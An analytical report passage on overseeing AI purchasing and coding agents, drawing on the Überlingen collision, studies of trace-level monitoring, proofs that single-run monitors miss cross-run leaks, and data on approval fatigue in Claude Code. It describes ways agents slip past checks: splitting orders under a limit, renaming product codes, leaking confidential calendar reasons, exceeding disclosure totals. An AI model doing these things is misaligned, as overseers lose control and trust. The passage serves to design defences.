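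Gibbard responded to the clash with the Pareto principle by letting people waive their rights. In his version, a person should waive a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights or shared preferences, to an outcome no better for that person than the one the right was meant to avoid. If the prude refuses to read the book, the lewd man will read it, which the prude likes even less than reading it himself, so the prude should waive his right and read it.

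This works with an AI agent when the person can see what the agent will do next. The operations manager can waive her usual 30 days for one glove order if the bulk order is already on her screen. It works badly when the agent does the waiving. An agent may decide not to use a permission, for instance by placing one bulk order where it could have placed four small ones, but it should not waive a limit on itself, because that limit protects the firm. It also shouldn't be able to waive a person's right by predicting that she would agree.

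Other critics of Sen proposed *bargaining*. The two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man does not, without violating anyone's rights. As in the game, each side would gain by breaking the contract after the other had performed, so the contract must be enforced. At the wholesaler, the ordering service could enforce such a bargain by releasing the bulk order and the new terms together or not at all.

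Bargaining suits two people, or two agents that work for different departments, if they choose from terms the firm has listed in advance. It makes less sense between an overseer and her own agent, since she could usually change its instructions instead. The agent may also describe the benefits of a bargain in a way she can't check. A fixed form that gives the price, quantity, saving and payment date would be safer than a conversation, and would meet Besanson's objection to negotiations that nobody can audit.

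Robert Nozick, Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden each argued that Sen had misdescribed what a right is. On their general approach, a right is a permitted move, like a move in chess. The prude may decline to read the book, but this doesn't let him decide how society ranks the results. People can make their permitted moves without producing a contradiction, although they may all dislike the outcome.

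Software permissions already work this way, since they list actions rather than rankings of outcomes. The approach suits an agent whose moves have little effect outside its domain. It removes the logical contradiction from the game but leaves both sides with 2 points. It also does not cover the discounted glove order until the firm defines a joint move, because accepting the offer is partly a stock order and partly a change of terms.

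### Contradictory instructions over Überlingen

A mid-air collision in 2002 shows what can happen when a human and a machine both have a claim to decide and the people involved have no clear rule for which to follow. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the collision almost second by second.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both were at about 36,000 feet, under the control of one air traffic controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without ground equipment. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

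| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | Level flight |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb." The pilot has just begun to descend and continues | TCAS: "descend, descend." The captain complies |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction and the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
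| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent." The captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | The crew reports a TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb." The crew continues to descend | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised it again eight seconds before the collision. He had no official function on that flight, and nobody acted on what he said.

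Either source of instructions could have worked alone. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The danger came from one crew following the controller and the other following TCAS. TCAS could reverse its instructions only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and it never did so because they were descending almost together.

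The rules gave the Tupolev crew poor guidance. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, yet it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS. It ranked warnings about the ground above TCAS but set no priority between TCAS and a controller. One international document directed pilots to avoid manoeuvring against TCAS, while another left the choice to their judgement. A European leaflet advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft.

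In October 2002, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction unless doing so would be too dangerous, even if a controller contradicts it before, during or afterwards. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, now gives TCAS this priority in its procedures.

TCAS had particular advantages over the controller in those 36 seconds, so the case does not show that machines should generally outrank people in an emergency. TCAS coordinated both aircraft, while the controller spoke to only one. It tracked their heights continually, while his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. It also had a narrow task, and pilots could follow the controller again once the conflict was over. A firm that wants to give an agent priority over a person should be able to point to similar advantages.

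A priority rule also depends on the controller knowing that it applies. Controllers were already forbidden to redirect an aircraft that was following TCAS, but only after the pilot had reported the manoeuvre by radio. The Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, when the controller was busy with another aircraft. The BFU therefore also recommended work on sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

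Unclear priority was only one cause. The controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, which runs Swiss air traffic control, accepted criticism of its training and safety management. With a second controller on duty, the crews might never have received contradictory instructions.

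### Rules for the wholesaler

Unlike the pilots, the wholesaler can usually do nothing for a few hours without much harm, so it can make refusal the default in most shared cases.

| Situation | Who decides | If they disagree or don't answer |
|---|---|---|
| An order brings new payment terms | The agent proposes it; the operations manager and the bookkeeper must both approve | The existing terms stand, and the agent orders what it needs on those |
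| A customer wants a price outside the agent's limit and longer to pay | The operations manager and the bookkeeper must both approve | The agent offers its best permitted price on the usual terms |
| An order or payment looks wrong | The agent or either employee may put it on hold | It stays on hold until the person responsible for that domain releases it |
| The agent and the operations manager give different instructions about one order | The operations manager's instruction takes priority | If the order has already left, she asks the supplier to cancel it |

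For the glove order, the two approvals would take a few hours and might lose the firm $540. That is tolerable because it ensures that the person who has to pay the bill has agreed to pay it early. If the same supplier made the same offer every month, the two employees could agree on a standing rule, such as accepting 10-day terms whenever the discount is at least 8% and the bank balance is above $40,000.

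The operations manager's priority works only if her instructions reach the ordering service. If she cancels an order by phone and records it the next morning, the agent may see a shortage overnight and order the gloves again. She should cancel through the service, which can then stop the agent from replacing the order until she allows it. Both approvals should also refer to the same written offer, so that any change goes back to both people.

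## When permitted steps add up to a decision nobody authorised

Because the wholesaler's $5,000 limit applies to each order separately, the agent could place two $4,000 orders for takeaway boxes on the same afternoon. Every check would have worked as designed, but the agent would have made an $8,000 purchase that the operations manager was supposed to decide on.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) names this kind of failure, in which each step passes its own check but the steps together break a rule about the whole. Detecting it takes a *trace*, the complete ordered record of what an agent or workflow did. A *step-level* check covers one action and the situation at that moment, while a *trace-level* check also covers what came before. A more accurate step-level check would not have stopped the second order of boxes, which was wrong only because there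 had already been a first.

The paper describes four types of violation, mostly through invented cases from commercial insurance. It reports no tests of the detector it proposes, and three of its four authors use addresses at a company, runctrl.ai. It is useful as a list of what to look for, but it doesn't show how often these violations happen.

### Totals that nothing adds up

The simplest type is the *cumulative sum violation*. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and no more than $250 a day. In one day it makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. The firm has written down the daily limit, but no step compares the day's spending with it, so the firm has to add a gate that keeps the running total.

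The total can also be a measure of risk. A loan applicant's income, requested amount and debts could each pass their own test even though the combined credit risk is high enough to need a referral. If no step calculates the combined risk, nobody refers the case.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents, each of which could order up to $50,000 at a time. The firm would tolerate at most $250,000 a day in unrecoverable purchase costs. A price alert gave every agent a reason to buy at once. With limits only on individual agents, the fleet exceeded the firm's daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that limit on average. The fleet never exceeded it when orders were checked against a shared running total. Without that shared check, ten agents stayed within the daily limit, but a thousand reached 48 times the limit.

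The check against the shared total has to block an order before it is sent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a rule that halted all buying once recorded losses reached the limit, but when the loss figures arrived late, the fleet still ended at 2.2 times the limit. The shared total let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and ordinary orders then had to wait for the next period. It also depended on a good estimate of how much of each purchase the firm could recover. When the price alert cut average recovery from 75% to 25% and the estimate did not change, the fleet overran its limit in 59% of runs. A plain spending limit doesn't need this estimate, because the amount is on the order.

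Two requests that arrive together can also exceed the budget despite a running total, because both may be checked against the same unspent amount. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, addresses this by checking the total and reserving the money in one step, before processing any other request.

### A check that comes too early

*Threshold laundering* happens when a figure passes a check and then changes. Suppose an insurer must refer an account to a manager if it has had more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account passes. A second document then adds a claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000. The insurer still issues a quote automatically, because the check has already run and the step that uses the new total doesn't apply the rule.

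Despite the name, nobody in this example is trying to hide anything. The firm can fix the problem by repeating the check on the final figure just before it commits itself. Kurady and colleagues object that moving the check to the end stops working when a firm checks several figures that become final at different times. That seems overstated, because a check immediately before the commitment comes late enough for all of them. Their better point is that this last check needs access to information and rules from every earlier step, which makes it a trace-level check.

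### A count that shrinks on the way

In *authority creep*, several steps each tidy up the information that determines who should decide. In the paper's example, an account starts with four material exceptions to an insurer's guidelines, and the insurer must escalate any account with three or more.

| Step | Exception removed | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application | None; the step flags an expired certificate, an address mismatch, an unclassified past loss and a doubtful floor area | 4 |
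| Standardise the property details | The address mismatch, because both entries refer to one property | 3 |
| Match past losses | The unclassified loss, as a duplicate | 2 |
| Judge which discrepancies matter | The floor area, as within a 5% tolerance | 1 |

The final gate reads a count of one and does not escalate the account. Any one removal alone would have left three exceptions, which is enough to escalate. It is hard to blame one step, since whichever removal came second would have taken the count below three. The insurer had permitted these steps as data cleanup, but together they determined who would review the account, a decision over which they had real authority but no formal authority.

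Kurady and colleagues distinguish between correcting an error, where there is one right answer, and making a judgement call. This distinction weakens their own example. If the two addresses are one property and the loss is a duplicate, the correct count is two and the account never needed escalation. There is a violation only if those matches were debatable. A real firm would also have trouble telling a correction from a judgement call.

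The fix is for the gate to recount the exceptions from the original records, using the rule's own definition. This works only if earlier steps mark removed items instead of deleting them. It can also fail when applying the definition takes judgement. If one language model removes an exception as immaterial and a similar model does the recount, the second may do the same, and the counts will match. For borderline cases, it would be safer to show a person both counts, with the reason for each removal.

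### Summaries that drop the qualifiers

A person who reviews a case may see only a summary of a summary. In *context collapse*, each summary is faithful to the one before, but the last one no longer supports the same decision as the original file.

The insurance example starts with five important facts, including a lawsuit, a gap in earlier cover and a past loss of $180,000 that is still under investigation. One step drops the lawsuit and the gap because neither affects the standard rating. It keeps the $180,000 but leaves out "under investigation." By the time the file reaches the underwriter, only one of the five facts remains. She reads the file carefully and approves an account she should have referred. More scepticism would not have helped much, because the facts she needed were no longer in the file.

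There is some quantitative evidence for this type. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had language models condense sections of 300 company filings to about 4% of their length. Other models then judged whether each text was good, neutral or bad news for investors. Their judgements of the summary and the full text differed for 31.5% of filings. When they reread the full text, their judgement changed for 7.0%.

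Caveats, comparisons and similar qualifiers made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues restored the original judgement in 37% of the changed cases by adding the missing qualifiers back, compared with 16–19% by adding the same number of other facts. Instructing the summariser to keep qualifiers cut the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%. Longer summaries shifted judgements less, but many still changed. The readers were models rather than people, and a changed judgement isn't necessarily a worse one. Each text was summarised only once, so the study doesn't measure how losses build up along a chain of summaries.

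The solution is to keep the original file and make the decision again from it before committing. Doing this for every case would take nearly as much work as having no summaries, so it suits only a few important decisions. An easier precaution is to attach the source to each summary. If the agent tells the operations manager that a supplier offers 8% off boxes, she should be able to open the offer and see that the firm can't return them.

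### How much more a trace-level check catches

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of check on 152 recorded agent runs, 72 of which broke a written rule. Many of the rules concerned the order of steps. In one run from a driving system, one program estimated how the camera had moved and another used that estimate to pick out moving objects. The rules required the estimate to be validated before it was used. It wasn't, but the final file still passed its format check.

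VIGIL translates written rules into logical conditions and tests each proposed action against the trace so far. Its developers compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which judge actions as the agent proposes them, and with a language model that read the whole trace.

| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
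| Language model reading the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

The language model had the whole trace and still missed a third of the violations, so the trace is not enough without a precise rule to apply. Li and colleagues also chose and labelled these runs themselves, and the set suits their method. On two other benchmarks, where most violations are visible in a single action, VIGIL was only slightly better than AgentSpec. A firm whose rules are mostly like "never email this list" would gain little from checking whole traces.

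### When one run is not enough

The four types so far all leave evidence in a single trace, if the trace is complete. An agent can break some other rules without leaving such evidence.

Computer scientists call a rule a *safety property* if any violation can be identified at a definite point in the record of a single run. The $250 daily limit is a safety property because the record shows that the agent has broken it after the third purchase, and nothing the agent does later can change that. A monitor that watches one run at a time can enforce only safety properties.

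*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of rule, using the example of a calendar assistant. A user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when she is free or busy. Under the rule, the times it offers may depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why another slot is busy.

Suppose two versions of the same week have the same free slots. In one, a busy block is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the block is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both versions, so neither offer is wrong by itself. But the choice depends on whether the block is an interview, so a colleague who knew the pattern could infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

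The rule can be stated for any two runs, *t* and *t*′:

If task(*t*) = task(*t*′) and free(*t*) = free(*t*′), then offer(*t*) = offer(*t*′).

The assistant must offer the same times whenever the task and the free slots are the same. A violation always consists of two runs in which the task and free slots match but the offered times differ.

The wholesaler's prices could raise the same problem. Suppose the agent may base a quote on order size and competitors' prices, but not on anything a customer has told the firm in confidence. It quotes one restaurant $60 a case for gloves, then quotes another $62 for an identical order after reading the owner's email saying that her other supplier has closed. Both quotes are within 5% of list price, so an overseer would have to compare them to suspect that the email affected the second.

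### Why a single-run monitor misses these violations

Pandey and colleagues give a short proof that a monitor can't detect any violation of this rule if it sees only one run at a time and never flags an assistant that follows the rule.

1. Take any run at all, and imagine an assistant that only ever produces that run.
2. The rule compares pairs of runs. The only pair here is the run and itself, and a run always offers the same times as itself. So this assistant follows the rule.
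3. If the monitor flagged the run, it would be flagging an assistant that follows the rule, which is a false alarm. It therefore has to let the run pass.
4. This is true of every run, including both runs of the assistant that leaked the interview. The monitor lets everything pass and detects nothing.

A realistic assistant could replace the imaginary one in the first step. An assistant that always offers slot 11 when it is free reveals nothing, but it would sometimes produce exactly the same record as the leaking one. In those cases, a monitor that read the whole calendar and every message still couldn't tell them apart. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its verdict, so using a more capable model as the monitor would not help.

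The condition about false alarms matters because hardly any useful monitor avoids them entirely. VIGIL raised eight in 80 harmless runs. A monitor that blocked every message once the assistant had read why a slot was busy would stop every leak, but it would also block many harmless messages. A more selective monitor might catch some leaks by looking for suspicious notes in the assistant's records. Single-run monitoring may therefore still be useful, even though the proof rules out a guarantee.

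A firm that wants to detect such leaks can accept some false alarms, compare runs as they happen, or collect many runs and audit them later. Language models can give different answers to the same request by chance, so one pair of different offers is weak evidence of a leak. The auditor needs many runs and a statistical test, and even then can't be certain.

Prevention is often easier. If the assistant receives only a list of free and busy slots, the reasons the user is busy cannot affect what it offers. The drawback is that the assistant no longer knows that a busy block is a lunch she would happily move. The wholesaler could do the same by having a separate program prepare each quote from only the permitted information.

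### Experiments with judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues showed the two calendar runs to nine language models, one action at a time, and asked them to block anything improper. They tested ten versions of the scenario three times each. Eight models never blocked the leak. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in 3 of 30 trials and blocked a harmless run in 1 of 30. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time, so they were not simply lenient.

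When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The models' failure in the first test is unsurprising, because they never saw the second run. Pandey and colleagues report no matching test on harmless pairs of runs, so it is unclear how many false alarms a firm would get from a model used this way.

In another experiment, a single trace was enough to reveal the violation. An agent running on the model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted on its own, but the user had agreed to only a limited total. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 runs out of 60. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still did so in 20 runs, and the difference could easily be chance. A guard that tracked the total prevented all such failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

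The second guard enforced the same limit that defined a failure, so its perfect score mainly shows that it worked as built. The first guard's weak result is more informative, because a firm would naturally try checking whether each action fits the task. An agent using a different model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

Pandey and colleagues also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the calendar leak by comparing its behaviour across many runs. They found no leaks in 80 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7% per episode at 95% confidence. Two smaller tests, for forwarding information to the wrong person and for sharing too much, also found no failures, but each had only ten trials, so a failure rate as high as 26% can't be ruled out.

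The researchers' first analysis of the calendar data reported a leak. When they read the messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one of them. Anyone who compares runs has to decide beforehand which differences matter, and should read some of the messages before believing the result. The audit covers only one model and one task, so a firm that changed models would have to repeat it.

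### What whole-trace checks cost

The first difficulty is keeping the records. A check can't recount something that an earlier step deleted, and many traces never recorded basic information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined recordings from three sets of agent tests and found no real timestamps in any of them. In the largest set, AgentDojo, none of the 6,899 runs contained an explicit approval, because the user gave a single instruction at the start and the agent never asked a question afterwards.

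They propose recording twelve things about each event, including the time, who acted, where the information came from, which approval applied, and the state of the system before and after. Storing these takes few resources, but the approval field stays empty if no step in the workflow requires someone to request approval. The wholesaler is better placed because its log already keeps every request, approval and refusal.

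Poor records also cause false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval" on the AgentDojo runs, but because approvals were missing from the records, that rule flagged every payment. The rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. They consider this suitable for choosing cases for human review, but not for blocking actions. On banking tasks, using the history to flag only transfers to payees who were not already in the account records cut false alarms from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%.

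Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a reviewer when real violations are rare. Nearly half of the runs in VIGIL's main test broke a rule. If only one run in 200 did so at an ordinary firm, the same error rates would produce about five correct alarms and 100 false ones in 1,000 runs. A reviewer who investigated all of them would soon be tempted to dismiss alarms without reading them.

Delay is a smaller problem for most office work. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace. The check itself took 0.27 seconds, while over 90% of the total time was spent using a language model to translate the written rules. A firm could translate each rule once and store the result.

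People still need to check the translation, however. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a rule restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. The model dropped the word "bulk," so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment. A person who read the translated rule might have noticed the omission. People also have to decide what counts as a material exception, or which facts a quote may depend on, because a monitor can't decide these things for them.

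Some violations stay hidden however the rule is worded. VIGIL missed one because a single script both archived a file and deleted the original, so the trace contained one action instead of the several the rule was written to detect. A running total can fail similarly if one supplier appears in the records under two names.

### A running total for the wholesaler

The wholesaler doesn't need a general system for checking traces. The two orders of boxes call for one extra rule:

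> Orders for the same product within any seven days count as one order. If together they would cost more than $5,000, including delivery and tax, the operations manager decides.

The ordering service can enforce this because every order already passes through it. Suppose nobody has bought any boxes in the past week.

| Time | Event | Seven-day total for boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The agent requests $2,600 of boxes | $2,600 | The service reserves the amount and sends the order |
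| Monday, 11:00 | The supplier's confirmation adds $140 for delivery | $2,740 | The service corrects the total |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | The agent requests another $2,200 | $4,940 | The service reserves the amount and sends the order |
| Wednesday, 14:01 | The agent requests $1,900 from a second supplier | $6,840 if sent | The order goes to the operations manager |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | The first supplier's confirmation adds $95 for delivery | $5,035 | The service alerts the operations manager, who can keep the order or ask to cancel it |

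The last row is a small case of threshold laundering: the estimate was within the limit, but the final amount was over it. The service detects this because it takes amounts from the suppliers' confirmations rather than the agent's reports. The detection comes too late to prevent the order, but the operations manager learns of it the same afternoon.

The limit should apply to any seven consecutive days, because with a calendar week the agent could order $4,900 of boxes on Sunday and the same again on Monday. Orders that the operations manager approves should count towards the total, since the extra stock is just as hard to resell. Somebody also has to decide whether small and large boxes count as one product. The agent should not be able to edit that grouping, or it could stay under the limit by giving the same boxes a new code.

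The rule covers one product at a time, so the agent could order $4,900 of each of five products in a day and leave the bookkeeper short of cash. A second limit, on the total across all products, would catch that. The firm could choose this limit by testing it on last year's orders and counting how many it would have sent to a person.

The same exercise would show when the product limit is too tight. In the week before a holiday, nearly every order of boxes might need the operations manager's approval. She could check the forecast once and raise the limit for boxes that week. She would probably give that one decision more attention than a dozen separate approvals.

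## How authority shifts to agents without anyone deciding it

The operations manager could lose control of what the firm buys without changing anything she wrote in the wholesaler's record. This drift can happen if she approves orders without reading them, makes so many exceptions that few orders reach her, chooses only among options the agent has picked, or forgets how to judge an order herself.

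Most of the measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Writing software is very different from selling gloves, but a coding agent asks permission for many small actions, so it leaves a good record of how people respond.

### Approving without reading

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before each action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected only 3% of these requests, but 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic concludes that many people approve single requests by reflex and review plans more carefully.

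The two rates are hard to compare because a plan covers many actions and so contains more to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of rejecting each request, they would reject at least one of sixteen requests about 39% of the time. A high approval rate also does not prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result in support of an automated check that it sells. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline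 during sessions, because the stakes were equally low throughout. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly.

A similar decline at the wholesaler would shift authority to the agent, even though the operations manager's name would still be on every approval. When she looked closely at one large order in five, her judgement settled 20% of these orders and the agent's settled 72%. If she now looks closely at only one in twenty, her share falls to 5% and the agent's rises to about 86%.

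### Permissions that pile up

Users who tire of approving requests can turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

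Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can also delete files. Someone who only wanted to stop approving one script could easily write such a rule. Users can also add a rule each time they get a request, but hardly anything prompts them to remove one.

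Turning repeated questions into rules is still good practice, and the wholesaler does it, but nobody checks the rules' combined effect. Suppose the agent sends the operations manager 40 requests a month, and over a year she makes four exceptions in the ordering service's settings.

| Exception | Why she made it | Requests a month it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for boxes up to $8,000 | A holiday weekend | 12 |
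| Orders from the paper supplier on its current terms | A two-day change in the payment date | 9 |
| New products that replace discontinued ones | A brand of paper towels disappeared | 7 |
| Orders that exceed the limit only because of delivery | $30 of freight delayed an order | 5 |

She now sees seven of the 40 requests, although the written record still assigns all of them to her. She meant the exception for the paper supplier only to get past a two-day difference, but it also lets the supplier shorten its payment terms whenever it likes, without approval from the operations manager or the bookkeeper. The record expires on 31 January 2027, but a review of it could miss exceptions that exist only in the software's settings.

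A software vendor can also shift authority by changing a default setting. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a program checks each action and blocks the ones it classes as risky. This may well be safer, since the program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, and auto mode ignores the broadest standing rules while it is on. Users can switch it off. But a user who merely dismisses the notice lets the vendor transfer her power to approve actions to the program.

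### From approving steps to supervising plans

People who stop approving each step may be supervising in a different way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting about 5% of turns to about 9%. A *turn* is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

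A rough estimate is consistent with that. Suppose each turn would have produced five approval requests, of which the user would have rejected 3%. Auto-approval in an extra 20% of sessions then removes an average of 0.03 rejections per turn (0.2 × 5 × 0.03), while interruptions rose by 0.04 per turn. On these figures, people intervene about as often as before, but at moments they choose. However, the five requests are a guess, and the two rates come from different periods.

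The usage data can't show that experience caused the change. They cover only one vendor's coding product, and experience wasn't randomly assigned. The analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start or given it harder work. Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help.

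A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to classify each meaningful decision in about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 as either the user's or Claude's. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This looks like a workable division between an overseer and an agent, but the study gives one average for all seven months, so it doesn't show whether the human share of planning is shrinking. It also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, where that share is presumably lower.

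For coding, the move away from approving steps seems mostly sensible. People caught few dangerous commands that way, so they lose little by giving it up, and a programmer can still test the finished code before releasing it. These reasons don't justify starting sessions with all checks off, unless the user is actually watching or the agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

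At the wholesaler, an order commits the firm as soon as it is sent. A monthly buying plan would show the operations manager totals and payment dates that are hard to see in 40 separate requests. But a plan approved on the 1st can't cover an offer that the glove supplier makes on the 10th, so she would still have to approve exceptions. She would be reassigning authority openly if she chose this arrangement and recorded it, but the same change would be drift if she just stopped reading individual orders because the plan had looked fine.

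### Choosing from someone else's options

When people supervise plans, whoever drafts the plans gains influence. Claude Code's most common reason for stopping on its own, at 35% of such stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, and some of the 70% of planning decisions that Anthropic attributes to people may be of this kind.

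How much control a person has when choosing from an agent's shortlist depends on how the agent made the list. Suppose ten suppliers offer takeaway boxes, and the agent shows the operations manager the three with the fastest delivery. If speed is unrelated to what she cares about, such as how suppliers handle complaints, her favourite of the ten will be on the list only 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, she still makes the final choice, but the agent has already removed the supplier she would have picked.

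Much like Zheng and colleagues, Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options can gain real authority. Park adds that the vendor's *alignment training*, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty, has already limited what the system will recommend. The *behavioural feasible set* is the range of recommendations that a firm can still get by changing the instructions it gives the system.

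Suppose a model recommends its usual option with probability *p*₀ when the question is neutral, and *p*₀ is above one half. Let κ be the furthest its behaviour can move from there, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Park shows that the firm can get the model to favour the other option only if

κ ≥ ½ ln[1 / (4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]

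A strong default is much harder to reverse than a mild one, because the right-hand side rises from 0.51 when *p*₀ is 90% to 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas that each had two defensible answers, one closer to the values that vendors train into their models. In one dilemma, food contamination was below the legal limit but rising, and the firm could keep producing or halt. Park first asked each question neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The table counts only cases in which the model favoured the more cautious or principled answer when asked neutrally.

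| Model | Cases in which pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The first row probably overstates how flexible the untrained model was. It gave the principled answer 49% of the time on average across all 20 dilemmas, so it may have been close to guessing, and a small change in its answers could count as a reversal. Testing three kinds of pressure also can't show that no instruction would work. Many firms would in any case want a model that doesn't give up on food safety when money is short.

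The difference between vendors matters more here, because a firm that changes models may change which recommendations it can get. Training can also change whose interests come first. When Park asked Llama to rank five stakeholder groups, the share of rankings with shareholders first fell from 69% before alignment training to 28% afterwards, while the share with customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The rankings remained about as uneven as before. A model update at the wholesaler could move the cheapest supplier from the top of the list to the bottom without any change to anyone's permissions.

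Park measured what models recommend but did not test whether managers follow those recommendations. The claim that a model's leanings become a firm's decisions therefore rests on theory. It is most plausible when the person choosing is too busy, or knows too little, to think of an option the model didn't list.

### Losing the skill to disagree

An overseer who can no longer judge a proposal keeps her veto but has little basis for using it. Anthropic found some evidence that knowledge matters when people direct agents. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% ended in verified success when the model rated the user an expert in the task, compared with 4% when it rated the user a novice. Whether people lose such knowledge by relying on AI is a separate question, and the best-known evidence on it comes from medicine.

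Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was on. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

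Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

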